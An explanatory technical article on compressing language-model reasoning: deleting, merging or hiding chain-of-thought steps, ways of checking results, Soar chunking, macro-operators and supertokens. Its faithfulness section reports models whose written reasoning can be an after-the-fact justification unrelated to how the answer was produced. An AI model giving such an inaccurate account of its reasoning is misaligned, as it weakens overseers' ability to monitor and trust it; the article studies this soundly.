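# Shortening Learned Reasoning: How Models Compress Repeated Steps and How the Result Can Be Checked

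## What it means to shorten a chain of reasoning, and what can check the result

A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before it gives its answer. Asked for 17 × 24, a model might write that 17 × 20 is 340, that 17 × 4 is 68, and that the sum is 408. It writes this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, are language models trained to write long chains of thought.

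Shortening a chain of thought means reaching the same conclusion with fewer written steps, or with none. People do this with practice. Someone who has multiplied by 24 all week no longer writes down 340 and 68 when working out 17 × 24. Computer scientists were building programs that learned to do the same decades before today's language models. Skipping steps saves time, but it leaves readers with less information for checking whether the result is right.

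Writing the steps out helps because it breaks up a hard prediction. For a difficult question x, as *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) explains, a model that must answer at once spreads its probability over many candidate answers y. Reasoning z in between splits the prediction in two:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

The sum is over the chains the model could write. Writing a sensible chain and then getting an answer from it are each easier than guessing the answer without one. In the same work, turning on chain of thought in a small model from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models, raised accuracy by 24.1% and used 4.5 times as many tokens.

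### Why models repeat steps, and what the repetition costs

Reasoning models can write far more text than a problem needs. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (Qu, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives a primary-school problem on which the reasoning model QwQ-32B used 1,248 tokens and an ordinary chat model of the same size used 30. One QwQ trace in the survey is about a robe that takes two bolts of blue fibre and half that much white. The model gets to 3 bolts early on. It then confirms the answer, tries another reading of "half that much", tries other units, looks for a trick and checks whether it has misread the question, and gets 3 every time. On two mathematics benchmarks, *R-KV* (2025) found that small reasoning models wrote 8 to 14 times as many tokens as the reference solutions and repeated words and word pairs 5 to 7 times as often.

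Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, measured how much of a chain of reasoning comes after the model can already answer correctly. They took a correct chain of N steps, cut it off after step k, and made the model answer immediately. If k* is the earliest cut that still gives the right answer, the redundancy of the chain is 1 − k*/N. Average redundancy ranged from 61% to 93% across four reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems. In six of the eight combinations the median k* was 1, so the first step was enough for at least half of the chains. The later steps can still be useful to a reader, because a model that can answer after one step may have done much of the work in its hidden computation, which a reader cannot see. When a different model, GPT-4o-mini, had to answer from the same truncated chains, the redundancy fell to between 31% and 60%.

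Training explains part of this. Developers commonly reward a reasoning model for a correct final answer, regardless of length. An extra step then carries no penalty and might correct a wrong answer. Zhai and colleagues prove that under such a reward, no finite expected stopping time is optimal. The theorem describes the incentive, not the behavior of real models, which do stop.

Models also repeat work across problems. *Metacognitive Reuse* (Didolkar, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that derives the formula for a finite geometric series for one problem, then derives it from scratch for another. Models repeat case splits and unit conversions in the same way. Ordinary inference has no procedure for turning a recurring sub-chain into something compact that the model can look up.

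Providers charge by the token, so longer chains cost more. Qu and colleagues note that waiting time grows in proportion to the length of the chain. In the transformer, the design behind most of these models, computation grows with the square of the length. Long chains also fill the context window, the limited amount of text a model can take in at once, which leaves less room to try anything new.

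### Deleting, merging and hiding steps

A primitive step is a single reasoning operation that the method does not divide further. The example above has three: two multiplications and an addition. Developers can shorten a chain of such steps in three ways, and their choice affects what anyone can check later.

Deletion removes text that adds nothing and leaves the other steps unchanged. If the model wrote "let me verify that again" and then repeated 17 × 4 = 68, we can delete the repetition. Merging replaces several primitive steps with one macro step, so that 17 × 24 = 408 becomes a single line. A written step's granularity is the number of primitive steps it covers, so merging makes the granularity coarser. Hiding moves the steps into the model's hidden states, the arrays of numbers it computes while producing each token. This is called internalised reasoning, because the model still carries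 out the steps, or something equivalent, but writes none of them down.

Lee and Yu (2026), in *Valid ≠ Necessary*, present a procedure for deciding which steps to delete and which to merge. They score each step on how closely it resembles the step before it, how relevant it is to the question, how much information it carries for its length, and how far it advances the argument. The procedure deletes near-repeats and irrelevant steps (PRUNE), uses a language model to rewrite relevant but wordy or fragmented steps more compactly (MERGE), and keeps the rest (KEEP). On arithmetic, commonsense and science questions, this cut the number of tokens by 31% to 53% with little loss of accuracy.

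Cruder methods, such as a length penalty, do more damage. A length penalty is a term in the training reward that lowers the score of longer reasoning, and it usually penalizes every token equally. Massoli, Kuzmin and Behboodi (2026) object in *Reasoning as Compression* that a model trained this way will drop a crucial intermediate result as readily as filler. They treat shortening as lossy compression, like saving a photograph as a smaller file. The comparison also fits in a way that goes beyond their use of it, since nobody can generally rebuild the original from a lossy copy.

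The usual method for training a model to reason in hidden steps is gradual. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, start with a model that writes its steps and gradually remove them during further training. Other methods replace the written steps with something else. *Chain Of Thought Compression* (2026) describes replacing all the tokens of a written step with a single latent thought, a vector that the model feeds back into itself, and then training the model to predict the next written steps from that vector. *SYNLAT* (2026) divides methods into those that delete or rewrite visible text and those that stop using ordinary text.

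There is no sharp boundary between merging steps and hiding them. A model that writes 17 × 24 = 408 in one line has either memorised the product or worked it out without writing the steps, and the line looks the same in both cases.

### Two ways back

A chain of reasoning can be reversible in two senses. Backtracking withdraws a step and resumes from the point before it. Expansion replaces a short step with the longer steps it stands for.

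To backtrack, a model needs an earlier point to return to. A model that wrote 340 and then 17 × 4 = 78 can discard the incorrect 78, keep the 340 and continue from there. *REPOT* (2026) applies this to planning problems. A program replays the model's plan action by action and finds the longest opening stretch in which every action is valid, and the model then repairs the plan from the state reached at the end of that stretch. Researchers sometimes use the word more loosely. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) labels it backtracking whenever a model abandons a failed line of reasoning and tries another, even if it doesn't return to a particular earlier step.

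Robot planning gives a clear example of expansion. *Macro-Operator Generation and Predicate Selection for TAMP Operator Learning* (2026) joins two actions into one macro, which takes the planner from state x_i straight to x_{i+2}, skipping the state between them. The system also stores which objects belonged to which action, so the planner can split the macro back into its two actions when the robot has to carry it out. The single actions stay available, so a bad macro does not make a problem unsolvable.

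A language model that prints 408 has no such record. If asked to show its work, it will very likely write out 340 and 68, but this is a new derivation. It may be correct in every line and still be unrelated to how the model first arrived at 408.

### Three kinds of check

Verification means testing reasoning or its result without having to recover how it was produced. An outcome check looks only at the final answer. Massoli and colleagues use this kind of check for their training reward, which is 1 if the answer matches the reference and 0 if it does not. A step check tests whether each written step follows from what came before. *VERICOT*, for instance, translates the steps of a chain of thought into formal logic and tests them in that form. Proof-checking programs do the same with full rigour for mathematics already written in their language. A mechanism check examines the model's internal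 computation to find out how it reached the answer.

Checking the final answer takes the least work when a reference answer exists, but it comes late. *interwhen* (2026) argues that verifying only final answers lets early errors through, and instead checks the reasoning at intervals while the model is still writing. Checking individual steps is not enough to judge whether a chain has been shortened well. Lee and Yu found that models trained to grade reasoning steps give high scores to steps that are true but useless, so a chain can pass every step check and still be much longer than necessary.

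A mechanism check changes a model's internal state and measures the effect on its answer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) finds the internal concepts that are active both when a model writes its reasoning and when it answers directly, subtracts them from the model's internal state, and measures how far the probability of the answer falls. A large drop is evidence that those concepts helped produce the answer, while a drop near zero suggests that the written reasoning was an after-the-fact justification.

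Shortening a chain of reasoning limits which of these checks can be used. If steps are deleted, the remaining steps can still be checked, but there may be a gap between two of them. If steps are merged, there is less text to check, but each line takes more work. If the steps are hidden, only the outcome and the mechanism can be checked. *Latent Chain-of-Thought as Planning* (2026) points out that latent methods usually offer limited means of inspecting the intermediate states.

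### Why a check might take the place of a way back

For actions, reversibility is a safety condition. In classical planning theory, as *POLAR* (2026) summarises it, an action is reversible if some sequence of further actions restores the state before it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to keep side effects small, "especially irreversible ones", and to prefer approaches that are easy to reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) provides small-scale experimental support. Giving a simple trial-and-error learner the ability to roll back its moves reduced catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99% in two test environments.

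Fully undoing an action takes more than a backup. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) set three requirements for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen, received or acted on the change. Deleting a public message doesn't meet the third requirement, because its readers may remember it. Waghmare and Sufi's experiments also confirmed that restoring a file from a saved copy can erase what a colleague has added since.

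A thought that stays inside the reasoner easily meets all three requirements, as long as its steps are visible: the steps are recorded, the reasoner may cross out any of them, and nobody outside has acted on them. *Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) draws the same boundary for software agents, which are models that use tools to act on files, accounts and websites. It separates what an agent has in its context from what it has changed in the world. Cutting the text back to an earlier point always undoes changes to the context. Changes in the world may be reversible, open only to compensation (such as cancelling a booking for a fee), or impossible to repair. In every case, the tokens and time already used can't be recovered.

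Working out 17 × 24 in steps produces two intermediate results, 340 and 68, and a reasoner who suspects a mistake can go back to either. If the steps are merged and the reasoner goes straight to 408, no intermediate results remain to show where an error occurred, and the reasoner can only start again from the question. Anyone who wants to rely on 408 therefore has to test 408 itself. If it fails, little is lost, because a wrong answer that nobody has used has done no harm and the long method is still available. On this argument, checking a merged step is like being able to undo an action, because both keep a mistake from having lasting effects.

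Dividing 408 by 24 gives exactly 17, which confirms that 17 × 24 = 408. This check works whether the 408 came from partial products, memory or a lucky guess.

Casting out nines, an old bookkeeper's method, is a quicker but weaker check than division. It replaces each number with the sum of its digits, repeatedly, until one digit is left. For 17 × 24 = 408, 17 becomes 8 and 24 becomes 6. The product of 8 and 6 is 48, which becomes 12 and then 3. The answer 408 also becomes 12 and then 3, so it passes. The wrong answer 417 also reduces to 3 and passes. The method compares remainders after division by 9, so it accepts every wrong answer that is off by a multiple of 9, including 480, which swaps two digits of 408. Dividing 417 by 17 leaves a remainder of 9, which reveals the error.

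The first limit of this argument is that a check covers only what it tests. Undoing is more general because it works on mistakes nobody foresaw, provided somebody notices them in time. The checker can also make mistakes. *Self-Verifying Reflection* (2025), which trained tiny models to test each of their own steps and then retry or go back, proves that this practice raises accuracy if verification errors stay within bounds. Many questions also have no check comparable to dividing by 24. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists verifiability and reversibility as separate properties of a task, with mathematical proof at the verifiable end and open-ended research at the other. If a task has neither property, merging the steps removes a safeguard without replacing it.

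A check can also come too late to undo an action based on the result. If a clerk reads 417 off the screen and wires that amount, a later division by 24 will expose the error but won't bring the money back. Irreversible actions are a small share of what agents do at present. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled nearly a million tool calls, of which about 0.8% appeared irreversible, including emails to customers. The company's own model classified the calls, and close to half of them came from software engineering, where actions are unusually easy to undo.

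For actions, then, checking works better alongside reversibility than in place of it. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) runs a check before every step that changes anything, even if the step is reversible. Clicking on an email field is harmless, but if a cookie banner blocks the click, every later step works on a page that never changed, and there may be no later component that can correct the error.

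### Three meanings of "faithful"

People who shorten reasoning often want the short version to stay faithful to the long one, and the word covers at least three demands. Answer agreement is the weakest: the short and the long reasoning give the same answers. Step validity requires each short step to equal a correct composition of primitive steps. Causal faithfulness requires the written reasoning to reflect what in fact produced the answer. (Monitorability, how well an observer can predict a model's behaviour from its written reasoning, is a neighbouring idea and a more practical one.)

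A model can reach the right answer through wrong steps, even in a two-digit multiplication. Suppose it works out 17 × 24 by writing that 17 × 20 is 350 and 17 × 4 is 58, for a total of 408. The total is correct only because the errors cancel, since the two products should be 340 and 68.

| What the model writes | Where its 408 came from | Answer agreement | Step validity | Causal faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
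| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | adding the two products | yes | yes | yes |
| 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68, total 408 | memory | yes | yes | no |
| 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408 | adding the two products | yes | no | yes |
| 17 × 20 = 350, 17 × 4 = 58, total 408 | memory | yes | no | no |

An outcome check passes all four rows, but a step check rejects the rows with 350 and 58. Models often reach correct answers through flawed steps, so *FACT-E* (2026) scores a chain's soundness separately from its agreement with the answer. Neither check shows whether an answer came from the written products or from memory.

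To tell these cases apart, researchers change the written 68 to 78 and let the model finish. If the model uses the written number, it will now answer 418. If it still answers 408, it was not working from the written products. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) calls the latter pattern skip-step reasoning and defines it as an answer that depends only on the original expression, whatever the intermediate expression is. A related test deletes a step and checks whether the answer changes. As *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) acknowledges, this test can mislead, because a model with several independent routes to the answer may have used the step when it was present and still reach the same answer without it.

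Anthropic asks for causal faithfulness in the constitution for its Claude models, which says that Claude's visible reasoning should "reflect the true, underlying reasoning that drives its final behavior". Causal faithfulness is also the hardest kind to establish. According to *SIFT* (2026), nobody can observe it directly, so researchers approximate it, for example by planting a decisive hint and checking whether the written chain omits it, or by having experts audit the chain.

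In the extreme case, the model answers 17 × 24 with only "408", which agrees with the long calculation. Whether this is a valid macro step depends on what the model does with other numbers. A model that has memorised this product but guesses at 17 × 26 gives the right answer here without having learned to multiply in one step. Because the model wrote no reasoning, there is no text to test for causal faithfulness. Trying more products would show how far the agreement extends, but only examining the inside of the model could show what produced it.

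## Soar: rules built from a record of the reasoning they replace

Soar is a cognitive architecture, a general design for problem-solving programs that uses the same memories and reasoning cycle for every task. John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell began developing it in the early 1980s, and people still use it. A Soar program stores its know-how as if-then rules. It learns by writing new rules that do the work of several old ones, and it builds each new rule from a record of the steps the rule will replace.

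In *Chunking in Soar*, Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell (1985) call this chunking, a name taken from psychology, where a chunk is a symbol that stands for a pattern of other symbols. Psychologists had used chunks to explain why chess masters reproduce positions better than novices do. Newell and Rosenbloom had also used them to model practice. The time a person needs for a task falls roughly as a power of the number of times they have done it, and the model reproduced this pattern by replacing complicated processing with stored chunks.

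### From an impasse to a rule

Soar keeps the facts of its current situation in a working memory. Every rule whose conditions match those facts fires, which may add facts that let other rules fire, until nothing new matches. Some rules add preferences about what to do next, and Soar uses these to choose. Soar reaches an impasse when it can't choose because there are no candidates, the preferences don't favor one candidate over the others, or the preferences contradict each other.

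When Soar reaches an impasse, it opens a subgoal, a separate workspace for reasoning about how to get past it. The earlier facts stay visible there. If the reasoning produces a fact that belongs to the situation outside the subgoal, that fact is the subgoal's result. Once the impasse is resolved, Soar discards the rest of the workspace.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to fetch parcel P7 and has no rule for where to go first. In the subgoal, three primitive rules fire:

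1. If a parcel is on a shelf and the shelf is in a room, then the parcel is in that room.
2. If a parcel is in a room and a key opens that room, then the parcel needs that key.
3. If a parcel needs a key and the key hangs on a hook, then go to that hook first.

The robot already knew that P7 is on shelf S2, that S2 is in room R4, that key K9 opens R4 and that K9 hangs on hook H1. It uses rule 1 to infer that P7 is in R4, rule 2 to infer that K9 is needed for P7, and rule 3 to reach the result, which is to go to H1.

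Soar now works backwards from the result. Rule 3 used two facts. One of them, the position of the key, was there before the impasse, so it becomes a condition of the new rule. The other, that P7 needs K9, arose inside the subgoal, so Soar goes back to the rule that produced it and looks at what that rule used. It continues until only facts from before the impasse remain, which in this case are the four that the robot started with. Then it replaces the particular names with variables, using the same variable wherever the same object appeared:

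*If parcel p is on shelf s, s is in room r, key k opens r, and k hangs on hook h, then go to h first.*

Soar stores this rule at once. For the next parcel, the rule fires without an impasse, and the two intermediate conclusions, which room and which key, no longer appear. In some practical systems, one rule can replace hundreds of rule firings, according to *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of the Soar manual.

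The new rule doesn't mention the parcel's colour or the robot's battery level, because no primitive rule tested them. Laird and colleagues regarded such omissions as the main source of generality. They ran Soar on the Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, and one of the rules it learned did not mention which tile was moving. That depended on how they had described the board. If a program stores the board as a list whose first entry is the position of tile 1, it can't look up a position without naming the tile, so each rule it learns will apply only to the tile it names.

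The 1985 version was less selective than the example suggests. It turned every earlier fact that any rule in the subgoal had matched into a condition of the new rule, including facts matched on the way to a dead end, so some rules were narrower than they needed to be. Laird and colleagues already had an experimental version that traced only the facts the result depended on.

### What the record justifies

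The trace works much like a proof. Given the three primitive rules, the four conditions imply the conclusion for any parcel, shelf, room, key and hook, so Soar can learn the new rule from one example. A program that learned from statistics would have to see many parcels to conclude that their colour doesn't matter.

Researchers in the 1980s called this approach explanation-based learning, and Rosenbloom (1990) describes chunking as a variation on it. Ellman's survey, *Explanation-Based Learning*, says that such systems make justified generalisations from single examples and rely on background knowledge of the domain. Any fault in that knowledge therefore carries over into the learned rule. For example, if some rooms need two keys, rule 2 is wrong and so is the rule built from it.

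The manual defines a learned rule as correct if, when the rule is prevented from firing, the agent reaches the impasse again, repeats the same reasoning and produces the same results as the rule would have. This is step validity, and an engineer can test it directly because Soar keeps the primitive rules when it learns a new one.

Soar's learned rules can also be expanded. A module called the explainer can record how the program formed each rule, and a user can then go through the original rule firings one at a time. The manual's example is a rule for moving a robot gripper above a block, with 14 conditions and 2 actions. The explainer expands it into five rule firings and lists whether each fact came from outside the subgoal or from another of the five. Unlike a language model's later account of how it got 408, this record shows the steps the program actually took. But someone must have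 turned on recording before Soar learned the rule, because the rule itself doesn't contain its history.

### Recording why a rule matched

For a long time, Soar recorded which facts its rules had matched but not why. Suppose rule 3 applies only to parcels under 5 kg, and parcel P7 weighs 2 kg. An older version would have recorded only the weight, 2 kg, so its new rule would have applied only to parcels of exactly 2 kg.

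Current versions of Soar use explanation-based behaviour summarisation, which also records the variables and limits in the primitive rules. Soar follows each variable from rule to rule. When one rule creates a fact and another tests it, the corresponding variables in the two rules must refer to the same thing, so Soar joins them. If one of the two rules names a specific value, Soar uses that value in the new rule instead of a variable. Soar keeps track of each variable's limits, such as "under 5 kg", and adds them to the new rule's conditions at the end.

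The manual compares the two methods on a program that does column subtraction. Soar 9.4 learned 1,263 rules, while Soar 9.6 learned 8. One of the old rules covered a column with 0 above 7, followed by a column with a 0 on top and then one with a 5. Its replacement covers any column whose top digit is too small when the next column has a 0 on top and the borrowing has to go one column further.

This generality has a limit that matters for arithmetic. The subtraction program looks up its number facts in working memory. If a rule in the middle of the reasoning calculates a number instead, Soar cannot express a later test on that number as a condition of a single rule, so it fixes the inputs to the calculation at the values used. A program that calculated 17 × 20 and 17 × 4 in its first two rules and added them in a third would therefore learn a correct rule that applies only to 17 × 24.

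### Where the justification fails

A rule is overgeneral if it can fire in situations where the original reasoning would not have happened. One cause is reasoning from the absence of a fact. Suppose another rule in the robot's subgoal writes a warning whenever a room has an alarm, and rule 3 fires only if there is no warning. Room R4 has no alarm, so no warning appears, and the robot goes to the hook. Soar can trace a fact back to the rule that created it, but no rule created the absence of a warning. Soar therefore leaves the test for a warning out of the new rule, which will later send the robot to collect the key of a room with an alarm.

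If the programmer writes the warning into the main situation before the impasse, Soar can include its absence as a condition. Laird and colleagues handled absent facts the same way in 1985. The current version also has a filter that rejects any rule whose reasoning depended on something missing from the subgoal. The filter is off by default because tests for missing facts are often harmless, and some programs use them so much that they would learn nothing with the filter on.

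A new rule can also omit the reasons for a choice. If the robot preferred one route because the floor of the other was wet, the rule may recommend that route whether or not the other floor is wet. Soar's designers originally assumed that preferences would only speed up a search and would not affect whether its result was correct. Programmers did not always follow this assumption, so Soar now has a setting that traces the reasons for choices as well. It takes extra time and is also off by default. If the program chose at random, no rule can be correct, because the same situation might lead to a different result next time. Soar marks such choices and discards any rule whose trace includes one.

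Facts recalled from long-term memory cause a different problem. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022) describes two memories that Soar has besides its rules: a semantic memory for general facts and an episodic memory for past experiences. If the robot recalls in the subgoal that K9 opens R4, Soar treats the fact as part of the subgoal and does not make it a condition of the learned rule. If someone later changes the lock, the rule will still fire. The program also cannot access the reason its memory returned that fact and not another.

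Two more faults concern the form of the reasoning. The first occurs when Soar reaches a conclusion in a subgoal only because it has tried every option, since no earlier fact corresponds to "everything has been tried". Programmers can mark such cases so that Soar doesn't learn from them, which the manual calls "a bit of a hack". The second can occur when several facts lead to the same intermediate conclusion. If two keys open a room, Soar may record once in the subgoal that the room can be opened and produce one result, but the learned rule matches once for each key and produces two.

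According to the Soar manual, a program could detect nearly all of these situations and avoid learning from them. Version 9.6.0 has an optional filter for only one, the absent facts. Chunking is off by default. The record of dependencies is strong evidence for a learned rule only where it covers everything that affected the result.

### Macro-operators

A macro-operator is a sequence of actions that a program treats as a single action. In 1972, Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson added macro-operators to STRIPS, a planner for a mobile robot. STRIPS saved each successful plan in a triangular table that showed which later actions relied on which effects of earlier ones.

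In 1985, Richard Korf showed that a program with a table of 35 macros can solve the Eight Puzzle from any of the 181,440 solvable starting positions without searching. Players usually place one tile at a time, but often they can't place tile 3 without moving tile 2 out of the way. Each of Korf's macros places one more tile and may disturb the earlier ones, but has them all back in position by the time it finishes. The table has a column for each tile and a row for each place where that tile might be. For example, if the blank is in the top left corner and belongs in the centre, the entry is "ul", which means move a tile up, then move a tile left.

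Korf's macros are easy to expand because each one is a list of its moves. The program still makes every move and saves only the search for them. Soar's warehouse rule saves more, because Soar no longer draws the intermediate conclusions.

Laird and colleagues had Soar learn Korf's macros with its ordinary chunking. Each time Soar placed a tile, it learned one rule for each choice along the way. Each rule favoured the move that had worked. In later puzzles these rules fired one after another and led Soar straight to the solution. Soar did not store the moves as a sequence, so it still made a decision at every move.

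### When correct shortcuts slow a program down

A program has to check whether a learned rule applies before using it. This check takes computation whether or not the rule fires, and the amount can be large. Laird and colleagues describe a kind of rule that copies seven similar facts from one state of the Eight Puzzle to the next. Written in the obvious way, the rule has seven interchangeable conditions, which match the seven facts in 7! = 5,040 ways. They avoided this by merging the seven conditions into one.

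Steven Minton studied this problem in PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. For such knowledge to be useful, as Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, put it, the total benefit of applying it must exceed the total cost of testing whether it applies. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota Duluth give Minton's measure as a formula:

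utility = (average saving × frequency of application) − average cost of matching

The frequency is the share of tests in which the rule applies. Suppose each test of a rule takes 5 milliseconds, and the rule applies once in 50 tests, saving 200 milliseconds when it does. The average saving is 4 milliseconds per test, so the program loses an average of 1 millisecond each time it tests the rule. Researchers call this the utility problem, and it can occur even when the rule is correct.

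Minton (1988), in *Quantitative Results Concerning The Utility Of Explanation-Based Learning*, pointed out that most earlier systems had not measured how much time their learned rules saved or added. PRODIGY estimated the time each new rule saved, measured the time it added, and discarded the rule if it added more than it saved. Zito-Wolf's *Book Review* (1991) of Minton's full account gives the main results. Minton used several hundred randomly generated problems in three domains: stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop. PRODIGY learned from selected training problems, discarded some of its rules in a second phase, and was then tested on problems of increasing difficulty.

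PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those rules, it solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, close to its speed with hand-written rules. It also did better than a program that learned macros in two of the three domains. Discarding rules and simplifying them were both essential. Most of the useful rules came from failures or from cases where pursuing one goal had undone another. As a result, much of what PRODIGY learned was which paths to avoid.

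These results show that selection matters, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. The domains were small, and Minton had ordered the training problems by difficulty because the learning depended on their order. Zito-Wolf also points out that good search rules should help more as problems get larger, since each rule removes branches from a growing search tree, and that the data did not clearly show this.

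Estimating the value of a single rule is harder than the formula suggests, because rules affect each other. If two rules save the same search, each looks valuable when tested alone, but the second one adopted adds only extra work. *COMPOSER*, a later learning system built on PRODIGY, therefore tests each candidate alongside the rules already adopted. It adds one rule at a time, and only when the improvement is statistically significant. After each addition, it discards its statistics on the remaining candidates and measures them again. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, Garcia, da Silva and Thomas (2017) warn in *A Compression-Inspired Framework for Macro Discovery* that unsuitable macros may also substantially degrade learning.

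Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, observe that once learned rules supply a solution, a program may miss a better one that its original reasoning could have found. Measuring time alone does not reveal this problem. If someone hangs a spare key for room R4 on a hook beside the robot, a rule it learned earlier for K9's hook can still send it across the building. Because the rule fires, no impasse arises, and the robot never compares the two keys. It still returns with the right parcel, so a check of the parcel alone will pass.

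## Supertokens and behaviour handbooks: short names for recurring reasoning

Soar's learned rules save time by skipping intermediate conclusions. A language model can also save time by keeping its steps and giving short names to the parts that recur. A supertoken is a single token that stands for a whole phrase, such as "Let's check". A behaviour is a named instruction, such as how to count cases without counting any twice, that a model can cite instead of working out the method again. Software can turn a supertoken back into its exact phrase, but a behaviour has no fixed expansion because the same instruction leads to different steps in different problems.

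### Merging frequent phrases

Zhao, Land and colleagues (2026), in *Shorthand for Thought*, made supertokens with byte-pair encoding, a common way of building a language model's vocabulary. The procedure starts with single characters, finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often, adds them to the vocabulary as one piece, and repeats. Suppose a text contains the word "let" three times and "met" twice. The letters e and t are neighbours five times, so "et" becomes the first new piece. The procedure then adds "let", which occurs three times, and then "met", which reduces the original 15 letters to 5 pieces.

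Standard byte-pair encoding never merges tokens across a space, but an extension called SuperBPE does. For example, the text "let me check. let me try. let me check." has 12 tokens if each word and each full stop counts as one. The pair "let" and "me" occurs three times, so merging it leaves 9 tokens. The pair "let me" and "check" then occurs twice, tied with two other pairs, and merging it leaves 7. A model runs its whole network once for each token it writes, so it could produce the same text in 7 runs instead of 12.

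For each model, Zhao and colleagues searched the model's own chains of thought for frequent sequences to merge. Without restrictions, the procedure also merges fragments such as "is the" and runs of digits, so they allowed only four patterns: phrases that begin with a capital letter, phrases that begin with a comma, punctuation followed by a line break, and single digits after a space. They kept the 250 most frequent merges. "Let's reconsider" and "Wait, if" are typical of the resulting phrases.

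Many of these phrases connect one step to the next and say little about the problem. Once a model has begun such a phrase, the rest is easy to predict. Conditional entropy measures how hard the next token tᵢ is to predict from the text before it:

H(tᵢ | t₍<ᵢ₎) = − Σ_v P(v | t₍<ᵢ₎) log₂ P(v | t₍<ᵢ₎)

The sum is over every token v that could come next. If one continuation is certain, the entropy is 0 bits, and if two are equally likely, it is 1 bit. In 10,000 chains of thought by QwQ-32B, tokens outside the merged phrases averaged 1.27 bits, while tokens that completed a merged phrase averaged 1.03. For phrases of 16 tokens or more, the entropy was 79% lower than outside the merged phrases. A predictable token takes as much computation to generate as any other, so these phrases are good candidates for merging. They were chosen by frequency and the filter, and their entropy was measured afterwards.

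A supertoken such as "Let's check" differs from a macro step because it doesn't replace any primitive steps. The chain keeps the same granularity, and the calculations are still written out.

### Training a model to use the new tokens

The new tokens did not appear in the model's original training data, so the model will not produce them without further training. A model represents each token with a vector called an embedding. Zhao and colleagues set each supertoken's embedding to the average of the embeddings of the tokens it replaces. Random starting values did not work. They then used supervised fine-tuning on about 114,000 example solutions rewritten with the supertokens, changing only the new embeddings and the model's first three layers and last layer.

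They tested three models on five sets of mathematics problems: the 2024 and 2025 papers of AIME (an American school competition) and the benchmarks MATH-500, Minerva and OlympiadBench. The chains of thought became 8.1% shorter on average. The reduction was 6.6% for QwQ-32B, 6.3% for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 11.5% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a Llama model that DeepSeek trained on the output of R1. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on the same solutions without supertokens, which shortened the chains by only 0.47%.

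Showing that accuracy stayed the same is harder. A comparison may find no significant difference only because it used too few questions to detect one. Zhao and colleagues therefore used an equivalence test, which requires positive evidence that any change is small. They calculated a 90% confidence interval for the change in accuracy and counted the two versions as equivalent only if the whole interval lay within 2 percentage points of zero.

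Of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark, 3 passed: QwQ-32B on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MATH-500. Another 11 were inconclusive, meaning the results are compatible with no change but also with losses or gains of more than 2 points. Each AIME benchmark has only 30 questions, and the interval for the Llama model on AIME 2025 ran from a loss of 11.2 points to a gain of 9.0.

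The remaining combination, the Llama model on MATH-500, lost 3.3 points, with an interval from −5.4 to −1.2. Zhao and colleagues do not establish why. In their control, the model fine-tuned without supertokens fell almost as far, from 78.1% to 75.2%, so the extra training may have caused most of the loss.

Even a passed equivalence test is weaker evidence than answer agreement. Two models can both score 80% and get different questions right.

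### An exact code and a changed model

Zhao and colleagues call their compression lossless, which is true of the encoding. Rewriting an existing chain of thought with supertokens and then expanding them recovers every character. But when the fine-tuned model is given a problem, it writes a new chain of thought. Expanding the supertokens in that chain shows exactly what the fine-tuned model wrote, which may differ from what the original model would have written.

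Their own figures show that the amount of text can change. On OlympiadBench, supertokens made up 11.4% of the Llama model's reasoning, yet its chains were only 0.1% shorter. Each supertoken replaces at least two ordinary tokens, so the model must have written at least about 11% more text to end up at nearly the same length. On AIME 2024, the same model used supertokens at a similar rate, and its chains shrank by 17%.

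The training method matters too. LoRA is a lighter form of fine-tuning that freezes the model and trains small matrices added to it. With LoRA, Qwen3-30B-A3B used supertokens for 10% to 13% of its reasoning, but its chains grew longer on all three benchmarks tested. Removing the filter did more harm in QwQ-32B. The larger vocabulary could in theory have saved 17.7% of the tokens, but in early tests the model wrote 25% more, and its average accuracy fell from 63% to 40%. It now had two ways to write the same short fragment, such as a space followed by a zero, and split its probability between them.

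Supertokens can also help a reader follow a model's reasoning. Zhao and colleagues sorted them by keyword into types such as hedging, verification and changing strategy. A reference back to the problem was followed by a change of strategy 3.0 times as often in correct chains as in incorrect ones, and by hedging 2.1 times as often in incorrect chains as in correct ones. These are correlations between phrases, and a model can write "let's check" without checking anything.

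### How a model writes its own handbook

The behaviour handbooks of Didolkar and colleagues shorten methods, whereas supertokens shorten wording. A model builds each handbook by answering three prompts. It solves a problem, reviews its solution for mistakes and for reusable instructions that would have shortened the work, and then turns the review into entries, each with a name and a brief instruction. For example, the entry *systematic_counting* tells the model to examine each digit's contribution without overlap, so that it counts every case exactly once. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B wrote all the handbooks.

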